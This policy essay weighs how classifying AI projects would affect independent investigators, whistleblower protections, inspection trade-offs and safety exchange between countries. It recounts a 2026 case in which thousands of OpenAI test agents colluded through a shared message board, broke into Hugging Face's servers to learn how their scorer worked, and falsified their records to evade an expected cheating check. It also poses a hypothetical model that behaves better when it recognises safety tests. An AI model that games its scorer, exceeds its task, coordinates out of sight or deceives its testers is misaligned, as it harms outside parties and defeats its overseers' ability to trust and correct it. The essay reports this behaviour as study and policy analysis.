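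## What secrecy does to outside scrutiny and independent researchers

Iraq and Iran let outsiders see less after attacks on their nuclear sites, and a government that feared sabotage of an AI project might do the same. The harm would depend on what the outsiders contribute. Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether a government is cheating, whereas outsiders who study AI also look for faults that the developers have missed.

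Some outside groups test models by agreement with the companies. These include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, as well as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Companies also publish a system card with most new models, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Once a model is released, academics and hobbyists try it themselves and publish what they find.

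Independent scrutiny mostly covers models that a company has released or is about to release. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal one that only OpenAI's researchers used. Outsiders could not have tested it beforehand, and they learned about it because the company let three of them in afterwards.

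### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a published set of tests in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal store of software. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

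*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The agents also expected the scorer to check their records for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up any such check, and they worked out how to falsify those records. About 7 percent of the records examined contained falsified commands, all of them small tests.

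OpenAI's staff missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the rest from a talk the company gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

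### The terms of the investigation

In a July 29 update, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of the break-in, and that METR and Redwood would assess the agents' behavior. The three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and agreed with them on seven questions, such as whether the agents had collaborated and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. For commercial reasons, OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had contained more than 100.

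The outside investigators still changed what OpenAI handed over. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of everything an agent did and reasoned. They wrote in their drafts that this was not enough, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover the vast majority of the agents involved. On the last visit they also found that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others. They had previously taken it for a stage of the agents' project.

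*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, by The Decoder, reports that METR wanted independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had six days, and their agreement covered neither question. They also could not check a claim in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, although they thought some of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

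There were also too few investigators to read millions of words of transcripts, so they had AI agents analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

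A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The complaint is fair, but the commenter could make it only because the investigators had published the terms.

### What would survive classification

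If a military agency had been running the same tests in secret, Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in. It could also have published what it found on its own servers, since the classification order would not cover those findings. But it might never have learned who attacked it.

A classified program could keep using public research, including tests such as ExploitGym, but it would contribute little in return. Other organisations, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had reported similar message boards set up by other companies' agents, so Wijk and colleagues could point them out. If each developer's accidents were secret, nobody outside would see that the accidents had a fault in common.

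Reviewers with security clearances could read the transcripts in place of outsiders, but the agency would have less reason than OpenAI did to publish the reviewers' findings. OpenAI had customers to reassure, and the victim already knew about the break-in.

Publication also let others continue the argument. On the day the reports appeared, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) set out what OpenAI still had not disclosed. In the same week, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Someone who had seen the evidence under a security clearance would need government approval to publish either the report or the essay.

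### Who could still take part

The first barrier would be the citizenship requirement for security clearances. According to an analysis on Lawfare, non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, and about 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. All 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

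These figures are higher than the number of people a clearance rule would shut out, because many people born abroad have become citizens. But a naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai may still struggle to get a clearance, since investigators look at foreign contacts. Reliable counts of non-citizens at the frontier labs are hard to find.

The citizenship rule might also change who comes to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate have historically stayed long term. It also finds some signs, in limited data, that more of the talented ones now choose not to come. If the most interesting safety problems were open only to U.S. citizens, these researchers would have another reason to stay away.

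American academics cannot apply for a security clearance on their own, because an agency or a contractor has to sponsor them. A researcher who wanted to examine a classified AI project would therefore need the support of the people she meant to criticise, or of some other part of the government.

She would also have to wait for a clearance. Early in fiscal 2026, the fastest 90 percent of industry applicants took 227 days to get Top Secret and 156 days to get Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Later figures from ClearanceJobs put a first Top Secret clearance at 243 days, including 97 for the background investigation and 126 for the decision that follows, and a first Secret clearance at 197 days. If the three investigators had needed Top Secret clearances and had applied on the day they reached their agreement with OpenAI, a 243-day wait would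 have delayed the start of their work until the end of March 2027.

A government in a hurry could clear people faster than that, because agencies can grant interim clearances. The background investigation itself has also become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, again for the fastest 90 percent. But GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, says that first Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between 2022 and 2025. The timing statistics are also doubtful. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a post by Jones on a job board for cleared workers, reports that GAO found 86 percent of the government timing figures it analyzed to be inaccurate.

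Some other researchers could get a clearance but would refuse it. People with the most sensitive access must submit their writing for government review for life, whereas OpenAI's right to redact covered one report. Independent safety researchers depend on publishing for their income and reputation, and those who refuse may well be the ones least willing to soften their findings.

The Hugging Face investigation needed only three people, though, and a government could give three good reviewers security clearances well before an accident. But it would have to choose them without knowing what kind of fault they would need to understand.

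### What wartime secrecy did to inventors

Nobody has measured what happens to research outside an AI project when the project goes secret. The closest quantitative evidence comes from patents. Under a 1940 law, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and it withheld the patent until it lifted the order. Inventors could offer the invention to the government, but they could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed it risked two years in prison.

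Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the number of patent secrecy orders during the Second World War at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patents filed. They covered many kinds of inventions, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Officials chose the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then checked whether the secret ones did worse the longer they had stayed secret.

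Among inventors without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940, which had generally been secret for longer. The difference came from inventions made about three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross takes this to mean that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up work, but that people did not permanently forget the inventions.

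Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. A firm was more likely to stop patenting in a field if the patent office had made a larger share of its wartime applications in that field secret, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of the effect. Gross also searched Du Pont's old product catalogs for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents did.

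Firms with government research contracts fared better under secrecy. Gross found that it had no detectable effect on later citations of their secret patents, perhaps because they could ask permission to share an invention with trusted suppliers. Staff and contractors in a classified AI program would be in a similar position, while independent researchers would be more like the firms without contracts.

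The comparison with AI is imperfect. When the patent office held up a firm's patent, the firm lost a chance to make money as well as information, but independent safety researchers don't depend on patents for income. Patent examiners made most of the citations, so the citations show which inventions were similar, not who had read what. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, because they stayed secret after 1945. His study makes it likely that secrecy would shrink outside work on AI, but it doesn't show by how much.

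Gross also found that the secrecy worked. New technical terms from secret patents were rare in other patents and in books until 1945, when their use suddenly rose. A government that wanted to hide its AI research from a rival would want this effect.

### Why an inspector is also a risk

Reviewers learn things that a saboteur would like to know. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't.

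An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ in each period, and everyone then sees the result. If it fails, the other state's monitors still notice it with probability τ. Cheating is therefore exposed with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, this probability is 0.28 when monitors notice a fifth of failed attempts and 0.82 when they notice four-fifths. A state will keep an agreement not to arm if this probability, multiplied by the loss it would suffer on exposure, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. No agreement works if monitoring falls below a minimum level.

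Spies and satellites may reveal enough to catch a state cheating on an agreement. If they don't, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defenses are weak. If they learn too much, the other state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to catch cheating is less than the openness that would invite an attack. If inspection gave an attacker no help, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely let inspectors see everything.

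Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods of history:

- After the Gulf War, American officials could be sure that Iraq had disarmed only if inspectors entered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid the weapons programs. The same office guarded Saddam, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003.
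- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain refused the necessary inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of weapons were.
- In the 1980s the United States asked the Soviet Union for inspections of missile sites at any time and in any place, and then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed in 1987, after American officials had devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing anything about the others.

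The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of them.

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection is most dangerous to a state when the thing to be inspected is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when it sits next to other secrets. AI meets the first condition, since a model's weights are a file and the same model can write software for a bank or an army. Whether it meets the second depends on who runs the project. Inspections reveal the fewest secrets where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country, and the most where the military runs the sites. American AI companies are now close to the private case, though their military contracts complicate this. A military takeover would make outside inspection riskier for the United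 States even if the models stayed the same.

### An invented example

Coe and Vaynman wrote about foreign inspectors, but a government could apply the same reasoning to safety reviewers from its own universities.

Suppose that a project has a probability q of containing a serious flaw, and that outside reviewers would find a share d of such flaws in time to fix them, when insiders would not. A is the loss from the accident that the flaw would otherwise cause. Letting the reviewers in raises the probability of successful sabotage by r, because one of them might be a spy or might be careless, and sabotage would cost S. On average the reviewers save q·d·A and cost r·S, so the government keeps them if

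q·d·A > r·S.

Suppose q is 0.05 and d is 0.4, so q·d is 0.02. If the reviewers add one percentage point to the risk of sabotage (r = 0.01), the government keeps them whenever an accident would do more than half as much harm as sabotage (A > 0.5S). If they add five points (r = 0.05), it keeps them only when an accident would do more than 2.5 times as much harm (A > 2.5S).

Now suppose that sabotage would cause the country a loss of 20, and that an accident would cause the whole world a loss of 100, including 30 for the country itself. With r at 0.05, the reviewers are worth keeping if the loss from an accident is more than 50. The worldwide loss therefore justifies keeping them, but a government that counts only its own country's losses would send them away. It would be ignoring harm to other countries, and an AI system that escaped its operators could do much of its damage abroad.

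Nobody knows these quantities. A security officer can support a high r with a list of past thefts, whereas q and d concern flaws that nobody has found yet, and this may tilt the decision toward secrecy. r also depends heavily on the kind of access. The investigators at OpenAI read transcripts but could not query the main model or get into the company's systems, so a spy among them would have learned a good deal about the agents' tricks but would have had little chance to steal weights or corrupt a training run.

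### Whether threats could open a project

The example assumes that letting people in makes sabotage more likely, but letting in the rival's own inspectors might make it less likely. A rival that cannot see inside a project may fear the worst and strike, whereas one that has looked may be content to wait. In that case r is negative, and admitting the inspectors is worthwhile even if they never find a flaw. A rival's power to sabotage may therefore give it leverage to demand inspection, and the threat of attack would then make projects more open. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes inspections in this hope. Its case is stronger because data centers are already visible from space and hard to defend, so inspectors would add little to what a missile crew needs to know.

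The history in Coe and Vaynman gives this prediction limited support. Few states have faced more pressure to admit inspectors than Iraq in the 1990s, which was under sanctions and occasionally bombed, yet it still kept them away from the places that mattered most to Saddam's survival. The Soviet Union accepted inspections once its leaders had decided that these would embarrass the army without weakening it. By this account, pressure works only if the government thinks it can survive inspection.

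Inspectors of an AI project would also need to see its most valuable secrets. The essay in AI Frontiers argues that counts of chips and data centers probably do not reveal how close a project is to superintelligence, because new algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. But inspectors who understood a project's algorithms could pass them to their own country, and monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing it. Misjudging that progress in either direction could be dangerous. For example, a state that mistook a new cloud service for a bid for superintelligence might attack needlessly.

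Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party do the monitoring and report only whether a state is complying, though this would work only if both sides trusted the third party. Domestic politics may also matter. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes reach agreements during periods of uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, and that some of these agreements include intrusive inspections and others very light ones.

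Even a successful inspection agreement between the United States and China might do little for independent researchers. Inspectors can confirm that a training run has stopped, or that a data center holds no more chips than its owner declared, without checking whether the model deceives its testers. The two governments could also agree to keep the inspectors' reports secret, in which case China might know more about an American AI project than American academics do.

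## Whistleblowing and internal dissent under secrecy rules

When outsiders cannot see into an AI project, any warning about it has to come from the people who work there. If they speak out, a company can fire them, withhold their shares or sue them, and a state agency can withdraw their security clearances or have them prosecuted.

### How AI companies have kept staff quiet

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported this. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which complained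 that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

Other pressure is harder to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for insiders, point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. Nobody outside the company can rule it out either, and her former colleagues have to guess why she was fired.

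The researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris gave similar accounts. One said that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Executives at some top labs had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. The witnesses are anonymous, but their accounts fit the public cases. Supporters of a takeover can fairly say that the government would at least hear from these people if it ran the project.

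### A whistleblower at a California company

Suppose a safety tester named Nora works for a frontier developer in San Francisco. She finds that a new model, used only by the company's own staff, recognises most safety tests and behaves better in them than in ordinary work. Her manager deletes the finding from the risk assessment because it would delay the next training run.

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report dangers like this, so Nora first has to work out whether it covers her. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee with a California contract who reports a breach of SB 53 itself. For reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.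 Nora probably qualifies. An engineer who noticed the same thing while repairing a database might not, and a contractor would not, because lawmakers removed contractors from the bill during drafting.

The model must also pose a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold at a threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Nora needs only reasonable cause to believe the model meets it. It helps her that the law's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The deception must raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

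The edit by Nora's manager may give her a simpler case. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that developers must send a state office summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally. The law also forbids misleading statements, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the company sends the state the edited version, Nora can report a breach of the law without having to argue about how great the danger is. The summaries are confidential, so academics and journalists could not spot the omission.

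An employee can first report her concern through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to set up. The company must update her every month on its investigation and report to its officers and directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It must not send those reports to any officer or director she accuses. Her anonymity may not last long, since her manager knows who made the finding.

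An employee covered by California's SB 53 can also report directly to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company cannot enforce a contract that forbids it. If the company fires her for reporting, she can sue, and if she wins, a court can make it pay her legal fees. But the law does not protect her if she tells a reporter, a university researcher or an outside evaluator such as METR. The company could then fire her and sue her for revealing trade secrets.

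California's AI safety law would help a whistleblower less if she had discovered a theft. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that the final version dropped a duty to report stolen code, except when the theft led to physical harm. This omission is odd given concerns about Chinese espionage.

### European and federal law

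A researcher at a European developer has broader protection. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has applied the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can report to the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. If the employer punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for another reason.

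The EU Whistleblower Directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law. Hiding a serious test result could well be a breach, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the directive does not affect national rules on classified information. If a European government moved a lab into a military program, the lab's staff would lose most of this protection.

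The United States has no equivalent federal law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also protect people who report lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology. Someone warning of a danger would not have to show that it put more than 50 people at risk. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

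The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in Congress on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill, but a different committee, which covers health and labor, has jurisdiction.

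Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical language in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Senate then failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its version to the floor (POGO, 2026), so senators could not vote on the amendment there. Negotiators were still working on the final text on December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January must start again.

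A federal law could also weaken California's existing protections. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create whistleblower protections but block state rules on AI development for three years. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, has since been rewriting another bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws.

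### The same whistleblower with a security clearance

Now suppose that the government has taken over Nora's company and given her a Top Secret clearance. She makes the same discovery, and her manager deletes it again. What she can do depends on which part of the government runs the project:

- Energy Department: if she has become a civil servant, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers her. It protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She can take classified evidence to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand documents, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases.
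- Defense Department: if she still works for the company, under a military contract, a separate law protects similar warnings to inspectors general, members of Congress and certain managers. It does not cover contractors who work for an intelligence agency.
- National Security Agency (NSA): the 1989 act excludes her. It also excludes staff of the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, and the president can add any agency or unit whose main job is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

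For the first two, a state program gives Nora more than most private employers are required to. The danger she reports doesn't have to be as large as California requires. She can show her evidence to an official outside her chain of command who has the power to get the original test records, whereas the company runs its own anonymous channel.

These protections still have gaps. Some rulings have set a harder test for retaliation claims by federal employees whose job includes reporting faults, as a safety tester's does. A 2026 bill described on Capitol Releases would undo those rulings. The Senate has also taken up a bill, recorded in the Congressional Record, to protect contractors' staff when a federal official orders the reprisal. That would matter a good deal after a takeover, when the agency might order the company to fire Nora. A proposed Defense Department program would collect reports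 of AI incidents and include whistleblower protection, though Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns that contractors might become more reluctant to share unfinished models.

### If the NSA runs the project

At the NSA, Nora would use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Despite its name, the act is mainly a procedure for getting a complaint to Congress, and Congress did not add a ban on reprisals until 2014. The procedure works like this:

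1. Nora reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and to send it to the head of the agency.
3. The head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress, with comments.
4. If the inspector general finds it not credible, Nora may approach the committees herself. She first has to tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions on how to do it securely.

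The act defines an urgent concern to include serious or flagrant problems in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but it excludes "differences of opinion concerning public policy matters". Nora's manager could say that the two of them merely disagree about how much risk to accept in a race with China. A lawyer might also doubt that training a general-purpose model is an intelligence activity. Nora has a stronger case if someone has lied to Congress about the test, because the act explicitly covers that.

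The procedure failed at step three in 2019, after an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it fell outside the statute. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and the resulting dispute forced its release within weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 more inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments, which are the departments most likely to run an AI project apart from the intelligence agencies.

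Perhaps the agency suspends Nora's clearance while it investigates her conduct. She can't enter the building, so she can't work. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a submarine base laborer who lost his job for lack of a clearance, stopped the civil service appeals board from judging clearance decisions on their merits. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a State Department employee who claimed that his suspension was punishment for whistleblowing. The 2014 law forbids that kind of punishment. Nora can appeal inside the agency and then ask for a panel of inspectors general to review her case, but she gets no public trial, and any remedy must come from executive branch officials.

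Losing her clearance could also end Nora's career. If a company fires her, she can apply to one of its competitors, but if the state has merged the leading labs into a single classified project, no competitor remains and she would need a clearance for every job in frontier AI.

A whistleblower who goes to the press risks up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act of 1917, which forbids giving national defense information to anyone not entitled to it. The Act would also bar her from showing her evidence to the METR researcher who might understand it best. Courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial for copying the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge stopped him from telling the jury why he had copied them. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in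 prison for sending one report to a news site.

Secret programs can therefore offer protected channels that companies lack, but each leads to another official. Nora's warning depends on someone in that chain being willing to act on it, and she cannot lawfully take it to anyone outside. In California she would also be in a bad position, but she could decide that making the warning public was worth risking a lawsuit.

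### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

Scientists on the Manhattan Project raised objections, mostly through official channels. In June 1945 seven of them at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. They wanted the United States to first demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the weapon.

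James Franck delivered his committee's report to Washington himself, but Stimson was not available, and no one has shown that he read it. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note pointing out that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. A few days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, said it could think of no demonstration of the bomb likely to end the war.

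Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb effort and had also signed the Franck Report, then circulated a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, already distrusted Szilard and had tried to have him interned in 1942. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating the petition.

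Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version of the petition on July 17. He gave it to Compton because going through channels seemed the proper way to reach the president. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy on July 24, and Groves held it until August 1, then sent it to Stimson's office while President Truman was in Germany. An American plane dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army declared it secret, and it stayed secret for more than a decade.

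The dissenters might have lost even without secrecy. The government's advisers had considered a demonstration and rejected it, and wartime governments tend to get their way with the public. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46 percent favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26 percent preferred a test in America with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted whatever use would be most effective militarily. But secrecy let Groves, who wanted the bomb used, control how quickly objections traveled, and it kept the public from asking where the petition was.

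The physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, believing that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late that year he learned that Germany had dropped its bomb effort, and he asked to go home. By Rotblat's account, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a file accusing Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. The intelligence chief had to accept that the file was worthless, but he insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat's colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit on grounds of conscience before the bomb was used, but if others had left under the same condition, their colleagues would not have known.

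Rotblat's case is the closest to what might happen to a safety researcher in a classified AI project. At a company, a resignation can be a signal to everyone else, as Kokotajlo's was because he was free to explain it.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered one. Late in 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets.

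The commission held a closed hearing in April and May 1954. Its lawyer had read the FBI's files, which Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see because they had no clearances. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's phone and told the commission what he discussed with his lawyers. The three-member board found him loyal and discreet but voted 2 to 1 against him, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts. The commission confirmed the decision by 4 votes to 1, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

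There was a security case against J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had many Communist friends before the war, and in 1943 he lied to security officers about an approach from someone who wanted to pass information to the Soviets. The Atomic Energy Commission denied him clearance in 1954, citing his character and associations, and said that his advice on the hydrogen bomb was not the reason. But the prosecution had spent hours on that advice, and other scientists concluded that giving unwelcome advice could be punished. The Energy Department threw out the decision in December 2022 because the process had been unfair.

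Advisers to an AI project would face the same difficulty. Most people have a foreign friend, an old debt or an untruth on a form that could be given as a reason to revoke a clearance. If an adviser recommended a pause and lost their clearance a year later, no one, including the adviser, could be sure why. The OpenAI firing was similar, except that the executive could talk to reporters about the argument that came before it.

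### Protest at the AI companies

Employee protests have sometimes led technology companies to change their policies. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

The victory was partial, because other companies took over the work and Google dropped the promise in February 2025, five months before it signed its own AI contract with the Pentagon. Google had also become less tolerant of dissent, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

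During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at almost the same time. Within days, after criticism from staff and customers, it added wording against the surveillance of Americans. The letter did not stop the government from punishing Anthropic, and its effect on OpenAI is hard to separate from that of the customers' complaints.

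These protests were about how the military would use AI. Nobody has tested whether a mass letter could make a company stop a dangerous training run, which would cost it much more than losing one contract. The signatories also had considerable bargaining power, since several rich companies wanted to hire them.

A government project would have to recruit people who accepted its purpose, and it could refuse clearances to the rest, so fewer of its staff would be likely to sign a protest letter. Those who were willing to sign might not know what to object to. Most of the Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven did not work on it. They learned about the contract because colleagues discussed it on the company's internal message boards. Under a need-to-know rule, that discussion would have been a security violation.

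## Safety exchange between countries

A need-to-know rule that stopped an engineer from discussing a model's fault with colleagues would also stop her from discussing it with researchers abroad, even though the fault may well cause harm in their country. For example, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

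### What countries share now

Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot exercise in which members tested models with software that Britain and Singapore had already written.

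The British and American institutes work together most closely. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the Kimi K3 results. The model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software and never gained full control, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20. It got through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models got through six or seven times in ten. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do without the restrictions ordinary customers face.

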